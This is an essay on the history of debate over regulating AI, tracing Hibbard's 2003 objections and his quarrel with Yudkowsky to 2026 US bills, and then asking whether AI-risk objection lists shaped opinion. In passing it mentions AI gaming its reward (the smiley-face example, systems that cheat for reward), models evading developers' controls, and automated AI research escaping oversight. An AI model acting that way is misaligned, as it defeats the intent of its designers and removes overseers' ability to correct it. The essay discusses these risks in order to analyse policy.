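The speed of AI progress also matters for politics, because governments need time to notice a technology before they can regulate it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, relied on this point in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), a critique of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) sent to the SL4 mailing list on 26 May 2003. He wrote that the first truly intelligent machines were decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before machines became vastly more intelligent than people. He argued that the public would have time to become frightened and that politicians would respond.

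He saw three possible policies:

1. Prohibit AI, as Bill Joy had proposed in 2000.
2. Allow it without regulation, which he said the Institute and most members of the list favoured.
3. Allow it and regulate it.

Hibbard thought prohibition was impossible, because stopping outlaws from building AI would mean stopping technological progress everywhere. He thought voters would never accept unregulated AI, and that it would almost certainly be unsafe because rich institutions would compromise on safety for selfish reasons. He therefore considered regulation the best of "a set of bad alternatives", but he did not want it yet, because rules would only get in the way while nobody was close to building real intelligence.

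He predicted that politicians would be no more likely to allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. That prediction has failed so far. Machines have since surprised people with their intelligence, but by December 2026 the US Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most powerful systems.

### Hibbard's six objections

The message lists six objections to regulation in general. Three were about whether officials could understand AI, and the bluntest was that government employees are too stupid. Hibbard replied that government employees had included the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, as with any dangerous technology. The second reply is his best, because it means officials don't have to work out for themselves that a design is safe. But it assumes that the designers can show that it is safe. Today's neural networks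 are too opaque for that, so a regulator who insisted on a full explanation would have to refuse every application.

A related objection was that nobody can know what an AI is thinking, and that AIs will design successors no regulator can understand. Hibbard agreed that nobody could trace an AI's thoughts in detail, but said people could predict that it would try to satisfy its values. He would therefore trust an AI designed by a safe AI, and he expected such AIs to check one another. He gave the same answer to the objection that regulation would limit AIs to a level of intelligence that officials could understand. Both replies assume that somebody has already solved the main difficulty, which is verifying the first AI's values.

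The other three objections concerned people whom regulators could not reach. Regulation might slow the projects that obeyed it and let a project that ignored it succeed first. Hibbard answered that an outlaw project would be hindered more, because it would have to hide its computers and staff, and that the government could launch its own project. He cited a federal budget of $2.3 trillion to show how large that project might be. He was right that the most capable AI would come from huge facilities that are hard to hide.

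Hibbard accepted that an outlaw might also use AI to make destructive nanotechnology. But he put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, and judged that regulation would add less than that to the chance of such an attack. Suppose regulation halves the risk of unsafe AI. If that risk starts at 100 per cent, regulation removes 50 percentage points and is worth having even if it adds 20 points to the risk of an attack. If it starts at 10 per cent, regulation removes only 5 points, far fewer than the 20 it adds. Hibbard's reply therefore depends on the figure of nearly 1, which he did not support with a calculation.

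Finally, some countries might not regulate AI at all, which Hibbard called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing, that democracies would learn to cooperate, and that their greater wealth would let them build safe AI first. American companies lead in 2026, but China has not become a democracy and its developers are only months behind.

He then answered three objections to his own form of regulation, which would have required AIs to learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward:

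- Some designs do not use reinforcement. He thought that all real intelligence was reinforcement learning underneath.
- An AI with such values could be no more intelligent than humans. He answered that "values and intelligence are independent", an early version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.
- An AI should care about everyone, not just humans. He answered that any set of values produces losers, and that an AI with wider loyalties might decide to sacrifice humanity.

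### The quarrel with the Singularity Institute

Hibbard's list came out of an argument he had started on 9 May by accusing the Institute of ignoring politics. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers belonging to corporations and governments, and that these owners would give the AIs their own values, namely profit and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone else.

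The next day Yudkowsky (2003) replied in the same thread that the danger came from accidents. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones, and that people who didn't know how were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought Hibbard was imagining AIs that improve at about the same rate for everyone, with a morality that officials can check by inspecting the design. He said he might write the question off as "ordinary politics" if AI were like that, but he was concerned about AIs that improve themselves explosively.

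By that standard, AI up to 2026 has mostly been a matter for ordinary politics, because no project has gained a large lead over the others. Yudkowsky's point about fairness was also incomplete, because knowing how to make an AI serve everyone does not give its owner a reason to do so. Scott Alexander later gave the example of a power-hungry chief executive.

Hibbard answered on 11 May that he had never called regulation simple. He compared AI with nuclear energy, noting that officials check plant designs and that Americans who doubted its safety had stopped building new plants. An opponent of regulation could use the same example to show that a frightened public may give up a technology's benefits along with its risks.

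Yudkowsky then set a challenge that he said had defeated every supporter of regulation so far: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Within three days Hibbard had posted one. Any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations a second, with N perhaps 10¹⁵, must start with human happiness as its only reward. He proposed several means of enforcement:

- Private projects would need licences and would have inspectors embedded in their design teams. In a stricter version, only a government project could build such machines.
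- Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had an inspection certificate.
- Police would recruit informers among AI designers, who would fall out and turn one another in.
- Treaties would set up international inspections like those for nuclear material.

Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, and he listed surprises that could upset the plan. In one, a project would reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had set as the limit.

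The limit is now outdated. It was meant for superhuman machines but would apply to a single leading AI chip from 2023, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The means of enforcement are much less dated, and licences and embedded inspectors both appear in bills from 2026.

The compulsory reward was the worst part of the plan. In a message that Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky gave an early version of his smiley-face example, in which an AI rewarded for happy faces and voices produces "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work. They were still arguing about this three years later, in the exchange Hibbard (2006) posted under *Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky argued there that a machine can easily tell a smiling person from a picture of a smile and still count both as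 happiness. If he was right, Hibbard's law would have made a fatal design compulsory, as Yudkowsky had feared in 2001 that committees would.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people and compared the Institute with the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

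Hibbard's later criticism was more practical. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) argued that the US government would take over if the Institute ever came close to success. It cited the precedent of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose work on encryption the government had tried to suppress in the 1970s. In May 2006, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard asked whether the Institute meant to take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone but a government would enforce its design. Yudkowsky in effect answered two decades later by supporting an international halt, which only governments could enforce.

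### Hughes at the 2007 Summit

James Hughes made a political case at the Institute's own conference on 8 September 2007, in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007). He told the audience he had just heard that some of them hated public policy. He agreed with them that general AI was likely and dangerous, but he called it magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory to solve the world's problems. He contrasted this with the response to nuclear weapons, which relies on diplomacy and arms control.

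He started from existing institutions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement among about 40 countries, restricted trade in supercomputers and encryption software, and the Human Genome Project had set aside 5 per cent of its money to study ethical and social questions. He also described the Storm Worm, a network of up to two million hijacked computers that was attacking security researchers who tried to examine it, and urged the audience to talk to the people fighting it. He suggested licensing dangerous AI capabilities, as driving is licensed, and possibly banning some technology.

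Hughes argued that a police force hunting dangerous AIs would probably need powerful AI of its own and might not be able to control it, a problem Hibbard had not addressed. Yet Sotala's list, published the following month, had no entry on politics.

### California's SB 1047

Hughes had wanted to bring the futurists "in from the cold", and by 2024 people worried about extinction were helping to write laws. An arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would take about 3,000 years to perform that many. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut down any copies they controlled. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

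OpenAI objected that rules for the most powerful models should come from the federal government. Meta, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others said the bill would discourage open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and alter the model. Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers still feared being held responsible for what other people did with copies they didn't control.

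Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public false confidence, because smaller models could be just as dangerous. These objections were about who should write the rules and whom the rules should bind, so a person could make any of them while agreeing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Regulatory capture

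Most of the big AI companies had opposed SB 1047 or declined to support it. In September 2026, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the plan included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block training or releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

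David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argued that fixed costs would burden small companies more than large ones. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend all of its revenue. Sacks also said the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

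The arithmetic is right, but lawmakers can exempt small companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described Amodei's rules as applying to frontier companies, those that build the most advanced models. But such an exemption is open to Newsom's complaint. VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers must therefore either burden start-ups by covering these models or leave part of the danger unregulated.

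Supporters of regulation also worry about capture, but they feared rules so light that they would barely affect the largest companies, whereas Sacks feared rules so heavy that only those companies could afford to comply. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In a letter to Senate leaders the same day, a coalition that included the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Future of Life Institute asked that the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards.

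These critics' best evidence was a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

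Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's leaked draft bill arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than existing law did, and thought the company's business interests were winning. After other safety advocates reacted with similar anger, Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November plan, which included a power to block training, went further than the leaked draft.

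A company's motives can't settle whether a rule is good. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needed to keep its place in an effective oligopoly. That may be so, but Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by six weeks, which costs money. It is more useful to ask who sets the standards and who pays the inspectors. The leaked draft deserved the criticism it got over who pays the inspectors.

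In September, Sacks had argued that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability works well for ordinary harms, because the company that causes them pays. It works badly for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed what the company is worth and nobody could sue after an extinction. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. If one of its models had a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the company's expected loss would be only $13 billion, because it could lose no more than it was worth. It would therefore have too little reason to be careful.

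### China and open-weight models

The competition argument is that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Sam Altman's public positions show how much weight people have given this argument. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. On 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards work before crossing each new limit on how far AI may surpass humans.

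Under Amodei's plan, a laboratory that develops two generations of models a year would wait 60 to 90 days for each, or four to six months in total, which is about as far as China lags behind. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait. Supporters should acknowledge that a law binding only American companies would still reduce their lead.

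The usual reply is that an AI nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Yudkowsky's remark to Hibbard about fighting over who gets to commit suicide was an early version of this argument. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The reply is a good answer to people who think loss of control is likely, but those who think the risk is small will worry more about a Chinese lead.

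International rules would remove much of the conflict. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Another approach is to keep advanced chips from China, which Amodei has long supported and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, has opposed. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the two have disagreed about China and open-source AI throughout 2026. In early December members of Congress questioned Huang about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it. Hibbard's plan also relied on controlling chips, which the Megaspeed affair suggests is hard even when few factories can make them.

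Open-weight models weaken the plan further. Hibbard expected the police to track down outlaws through the large computers they needed. Training a leading model does require such computers, but running or altering a published model takes far less computing power. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law could discourage American developers from publishing theirs without taking capable models out of circulation. But nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous, which is the best argument for testing models before release.

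### State laws and government discretion

Companies complain that 50 states may pass 50 different laws, and they want one federal law to override them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived the idea in June 2026 with a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

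To address the complaint about burdens on small businesses, that draft concentrated on the developers of frontier models and left most companies that only use AI outside its direct scope (PYMNTS, *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition*, 2026). It also required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories. But labour unions and consumer advocates attacked its override of state laws, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override with power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In its letter, the coalition asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

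A single standard saves money, and its effect on safety depends on how strong it is. An override also prevents states from acting when Congress is slow. It might have ruled out California's November proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

Meanwhile, the federal government had begun to control model releases without a new law. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for early government access to new models. The order called the framework voluntary and said it did not require licenses. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

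Unwritten licensing is worse than written licensing in one respect, because a company cannot tell what standard it has to meet or show a court that it met it. Officials can also punish a company they dislike or go easy on a friend. Anthropic's leaked draft would have limited this discretion by listing the grounds for blocking a model. Safety advocates called this clause a loophole. It does offer companies some protection from arbitrary officials, but the advocates were also partly right, mainly because of the word "imminent". An AI that helps to build a slightly less controllable successor may never pose an imminent risk.

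### Three bills in late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals concede most to critics of federal override, because all three leave stronger state laws in force. Trahan had signed on to a three-year freeze six months earlier, but her revised FRONTIER Act sets a federal minimum instead. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

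On discretion, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect put the administration's existing practice into law. Jacobs promised due process, and emergency powers only for a "serious and immediate danger", which sounds similar to "imminent". But the SAFE AI Act would also let officials block a release for failing the government's ordinary safety standards.

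For expertise, FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to test models, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. SAFE comes closest to satisfying people who fear that companies will write their own rules, because the government would set the standards. It does little to address Sacks's objections, although it would make developers liable, as he wanted, for unintended actions their models take against third parties. FRONTIER would probably cost companies least, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

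SAFE deals most directly with AIs that design their successors. The regulator could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. However, most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that some people expected AI to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027. If that forecast is right, most of the measures would take effect too late.

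None of the three can do much about China, since Congress cannot legislate for Chinese laboratories.

### What Hibbard foresaw

The table matches Hibbard's six objections with the nearest arguments of the 2020s.

| Hibbard's objection, 2003 | Modern form |
|---|---|
| Officials are too stupid to understand AI designs | The government lacks expertise, and even developers cannot fully explain their models |
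| Regulation hobbles cooperative projects, so unsafe ones win | Rules slow down careful companies and burden start-ups |
| An outlaw may use AI to make destructive nanotechnology | People may use downloadable models for biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Other countries may not regulate | China will overtake the United States |
| Nobody can know what an AI thinks, and AIs will design others | Automated AI research may escape human oversight |
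| Regulation limits AIs to what officials can understand | Approvals and limits on capability hold back progress |

People still raise all six objections in some form, a higher share than for Sotala's 2007 list. One reason is that Hibbard collected objections to a policy, and people who dislike regulation tend to give the same reasons whatever the technology. The objection in the last row has partly become an argument for regulation. Hibbard had to reassure people that regulation would not keep AI within human understanding, whereas OpenAI's leaders now propose limits largely for that purpose.

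He also foresaw that AI would need enormous computers, that rich organisations would own them and that some projects would refuse to cooperate. He missed the arguments about open weights and about state and federal power. He said little about officials abusing their discretion, although his own story about George Davida is an example.

Hibbard's largest omission was that companies might ask for regulation and critics would then accuse them of self-interest, much as other critics accuse them of hype. He expected a public movement to force rules on unwilling corporations, which would cooperate once the government enforced the rules aggressively. He had written that powerful institutions would try to manipulate the singularity to protect their positions, but he applied this only to the values they would give their machines, not to the laws they might write. In 2003 Yudkowsky could still tell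 Hibbard that the Institute was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price".

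## Whether the lists shaped opinion or recorded it

Most people who revived Bill Hibbard's objections to regulation in the 2020s had probably never heard of his 2003 message to the SL4 list. An objection that appears in both an old list and a new debate is therefore poor evidence that the list influenced anyone.

Better evidence would come from what the authors left out and from how readers behaved. If the lists shaped the debate by teaching readers which worries were serious, we would expect three things:

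- Objections missing from the early lists stay missing after the audience changes.
- Later authors reuse the early categories.
- Insiders are slow to deal with objections that are not on the lists.

If the authors only recorded what people were asking, each list should match the questions of its own audience.

### Additions and omissions

New entries did reflect what each audience was asking or saying. In 2001 Yudkowsky's transhumanist readers wanted to know whether a community of AIs would outperform a single one. By 2015 newspaper readers wanted to know whether anyone respectable was worried, and the Future of Life Institute answered that question. Stuart Russell answered the excuses he heard from other AI researchers. Swoboda and colleagues wrote about distraction and hype because critics in the popular media, such as Timnit Gebru, had raised those objections.

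The omissions fit this pattern less well. Readers were asking about politics by 2011, yet neither Muehlhauser's published FAQ nor Scott Alexander's in 2016 had an entry on it. An accurate record of readers' questions would have included the subject, so both authors were choosing which questions to list. But their choices need not have influenced readers, since people still asked Muehlhauser's side about politics after ten years of lists that left it out.

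The omission of present harms may have lasted longer. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered defining the field simply as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argued that this conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations talk, partly because those groups tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Research on removing bias from hiring software meets the simple definition but may not seem to belong to the field. The shaping view predicts such an omission, but it could also reflect a division of labour with researchers in AI ethics, who already study present harms.

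Later authors mostly invented their own categories for objections, as the Future of Life Institute, Russell and Yampolskiy each did, although Sotala and McCabe shared text. The underlying arguments lasted better than the categories. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that most of the arguments he had collected came from or built on the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom made when founding the field.

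*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces technical safety research to the same two men through a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems: harmful side effects, systems that cheat to get their reward, supervision of work that people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and conditions unlike those in training. Muehlhauser had touched on the last of these in 2011, when he used his story of the tank-spotting program to rebut a proposal. The 2016 paper treated the same kind of failure as a problem for engineers to fix.

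The prediction about slow replies fails, because two of the objections that insiders were slowest to deal with, tool AI and gradual progress, were on Sotala's list in 2007. The Singularity Institute still had no clear written answer on tool AI in 2012. Perhaps the list caused some of the delay, because people who saw an objection there assumed that somebody had dealt with it.

### Experiments on refuting objections

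Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the arguments for a claim, and two-sided if it also mentions arguments against it. A two-sided message is "refutational" if it answers those opposing arguments. Most objection lists are long refutational messages.

*Testing a model of message sidedness* reports that experiments with 17 messages confirmed the pattern found in an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). Messages that raised objections and answered them persuaded people most, followed by messages that left objections out, and then by messages that mentioned objections without answering them. If the same ranking holds for objection lists, Yampolskiy would have persuaded more readers by leaving out the objection about present harms than by describing it without a reply.

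The differences are small, however. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of thirty choices in designing persuasive messages. They expressed the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message as a correlation, *r*. If half of all readers end up agreeing, an *r* of 0.1 means that roughly 55 per cent of those who read the more persuasive version agree, compared with 45 per cent of those who read the other. The prediction interval is the range in which the results of about 95 per cent of similar future studies should fall.

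| Comparison | Studies | Mean *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided | 107 | −0.002 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Narrative rather than non-narrative | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The average for two-sided messages is close to zero partly because it combines messages that answer objections with messages that only mention them, and these have opposite effects. Even so, the wide interval means that nobody can safely predict whether bringing up objections will help in a particular case. Adding evidence was one of only two choices out of the thirty whose interval lay entirely above zero. A long FAQ may therefore persuade people mainly because it contains a lot of evidence, rather than because it states objections first. Alexander's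 experiment in 2016, in which his FAQ did no better than ordinary essays, is consistent with that. (These figures compare one version of a message with another, so a small difference does not mean that neither version worked.)

Refutation may do more to keep people persuaded. McGuire (1961) found that supportive arguments alone gave people's beliefs little protection against later attacks, but refuting some counterarguments in advance gave a good deal. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened germ. McGuire suggested that people who avoid opposing views become confident but remain vulnerable, because they see no point in studying arguments for something they already believe until a refutation shows them that somebody disagrees.

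Later experimenters found that refuting one counterargument can also protect people against different ones. This result best supports the view that the lists shaped opinion, because it means a list could make readers resistant to objections its author never mentioned. Someone who has seen twenty objections rebutted may expect the next one to have a rebuttal too.

These results are harder to apply to people who read about AI risk for years. The early inoculation experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, whereas LessWrong's readers had often heard theirs challenged. The experimenters also decided what each person read, while members of a community choose their own reading and return to the same ideas many times, which could make the effect much stronger. But readers who are not persuaded tend to leave, so a community can look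 persuaded by its reading when it has only kept the people who agreed. Members can also argue back, as several did under Muehlhauser's FAQ.

Two studies on AI risk itself followed up with people later. About two-thirds of the effect of Alexander's essays remained after a month, and half of the researchers who answered Vael Gates's follow-up email reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. These follow-ups came within months, whereas some readers encountered the same replies over a decade or more.

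### What studies of the community found

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines how four activities sustain this community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

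Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community behind these decisions increasingly shapes how companies, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI. An objection list is a small influence on such a student compared with everything else, including friends and an employer. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues also noticed how heavily the community relied on trust and reputation, so it is plausible that members would accept a standard reply because of who wrote it. But their study describes the community's practices as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the lists from other influences or from the interests that led the student to join.

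Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, gives a more hostile account, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that by the late 1990s, transhumanists' open enthusiasm for technology had become a liability. In 2002 James Hughes advised them to emphasise safety and fairness if they wanted public support, and others began to present the same ambitions as a way of protecting future generations.

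Gleiberman also uses the word "inoculation", but in a different sense from McGuire, to mean admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. Gleiberman argues that Bostrom's warnings do this because they treat advanced AI as inevitable, which moves discussion to how to build it safely and away from whether to build it at all.

The point about inevitability is good. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that nobody could stop AI, and for years afterwards the lists had no entry for people who wanted to try. The evidence about motives is weaker, because people who had sincerely become frightened of AI would have written much the same things. Gleiberman quotes a 2002 page where the Singularity Institute called the Singularity "the most effective means we know" of doing good with money. The quotation shows that the institute's emphasis changed, but Yudkowsky was changing his mind about the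 danger in those same years.

Gleiberman also quotes Nate Soares as writing in 2018 that never building general AI would be a tragedy comparable to AI wiping us out. In 2025 Soares called for an international halt. A person can consistently want a halt now and the technology eventually. But a campaign to stop the technology would be a strange result if the warnings were meant to speed it up.

### Second thoughts among insiders

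Two researchers at Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford examined his argument in *Superintelligence*. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of it: a focus on alignment, the assumption that AI would make a sudden jump in ability, and the conclusion that catastrophe was likely. The argument depended on the jump because, without it, one system would find it hard to overpower all the others, people could learn from smaller failures, and weaker AIs would probably get caught trying to deceive their makers.

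By 2019 prominent members of the field were making arguments without the jump. The safety researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace thought that misaligned AIs could gradually push human values aside. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people care about. Adamczewski observed that nobody had worked out these newer arguments in as much detail as the old one, and asked people to say which of them they relied on.

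This shift counts against a strong version of the view that the lists shaped opinion, since the early lists had little or nothing on misuse or war as objections. But a commenter on Adamczewski's summary suggested that plenty of people in 2010 already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that they were now "inside the fence" without having changed their minds. Another commenter argued that many people who had relied on the sudden jump never thought it probable, only likely enough to prepare for. If a jump has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would end in catastrophe half the time, it adds a substantial five percentage points to the risk.

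*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with the second researcher, who had become interested in AI largely because *Superintelligence* convinced him. Garfinkel later cut his estimate of the chance of an existential accident roughly tenfold, and put the chance of a sudden jump below 10 per cent. He also criticised the step from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the AI's goals will probably be dangerous". He pointed out that most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open, but engineers do not build aeroplanes that way.

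That objection requires no knowledge of neural networks, so somebody could have made it in 2001. Garfinkel's main complaint was that too few people had examined such points, although millions of dollars and many careers depended on the arguments. He and his interviewer, Howie Lempel, discussed several reasons:

- Critics often asked why such a clever machine would do something as stupid as turning the world into paperclips. Defenders already had an answer in the orthogonality thesis, and Lempel admitted that he had been dismissive of such critics.
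- People who noticed a gap assumed that somebody more expert had filled it, perhaps in a private document. Others saw that the arguments were widely accepted and concluded that someone must have checked them.
- Concepts such as "intelligence" and "goals" are vague, which makes errors hard to locate. Garfinkel compared this to Zeno's ancient argument that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that it was wrong, but he thought nobody could say clearly why until about 1900.

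Lempel's admission is the most direct evidence that ready-made answers affected what insiders took seriously. Garfinkel agreed that a criticism deserves little weight if the book already answers it, but he thought the critics' unease was still evidence that something was wrong, especially because people who knew machine learning seemed more uneasy. He cited people who said that engineers normally solve safety problems as they go along. This was one of the common reasons AI researchers gave Gates two years later, though it sounds naive beside a detailed theory.

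Ready-made answers can also be right. The journalist Dylan Matthews had criticised acting on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that MIRI had rejected that approach years earlier, and that Yudkowsky had introduced the original example as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. A critic who misunderstands a position needs this kind of correction, but defenders go wrong when they treat a sound but vague objection as the same misunderstanding.

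Wei Dai questioned Garfinkel's account in the forum discussion *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He said LessWrong's members had noticed many of the flaws, and linked to four of his own posts and comments. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson, Grace and others had written good criticisms. But he thought that Christiano's influential 2018 post against a fast takeoff could have appeared in the mid-2000s, and that something had gone wrong if it took until 2018 to change people's minds.

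Another commenter doubted that the post had changed so many minds. He remembered people at leading organisations saying in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". By his account, Christiano was partly writing down a change that had already happened in conversation. The commenter also recalled bizarre deference around 2016, when people would analyse cryptic third-hand remarks at length. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. These are all recollections from people who moved in different circles.

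Garfinkel still did not want the field to shrink. He asked Lempel and colleagues to add a remark that the 2017 film *The Boss Baby* had cost more to make and market than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He thought the subject deserved at least five times as much money as the film.

### Newcomers, money and better AI

Changes in membership can look like changes of opinion. Suppose 800 of a community's 1,000 members expect a sudden jump. If 1,000 people join and only 300 of them expect one, the share falls from 80 to 55 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. The commenter who disagreed with Garfinkel gave this kind of explanation, saying that younger researchers with a background in machine learning had brought different views. Shah corrected him, pointing out that neither he nor Christiano nor their colleague Adam Gleave had started out in machine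 learning. Shah suspected that all three had chosen it because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Recruitment may still explain part of the shift, but in these three cases the arguments seem to have come before the training and influenced which kind of research they took up.

Funding is another possible explanation. Gleiberman argues that effective altruism reflects the interests of technology billionaires who invest in AI and biotechnology. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund spent heavily on the community for less than a year before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how those grants extended the community's influence. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes two scholars who think that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say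 in mainstream publications. If they are right, objections about corporate power might be missing from technical debates whether or not anyone had read an objection list.

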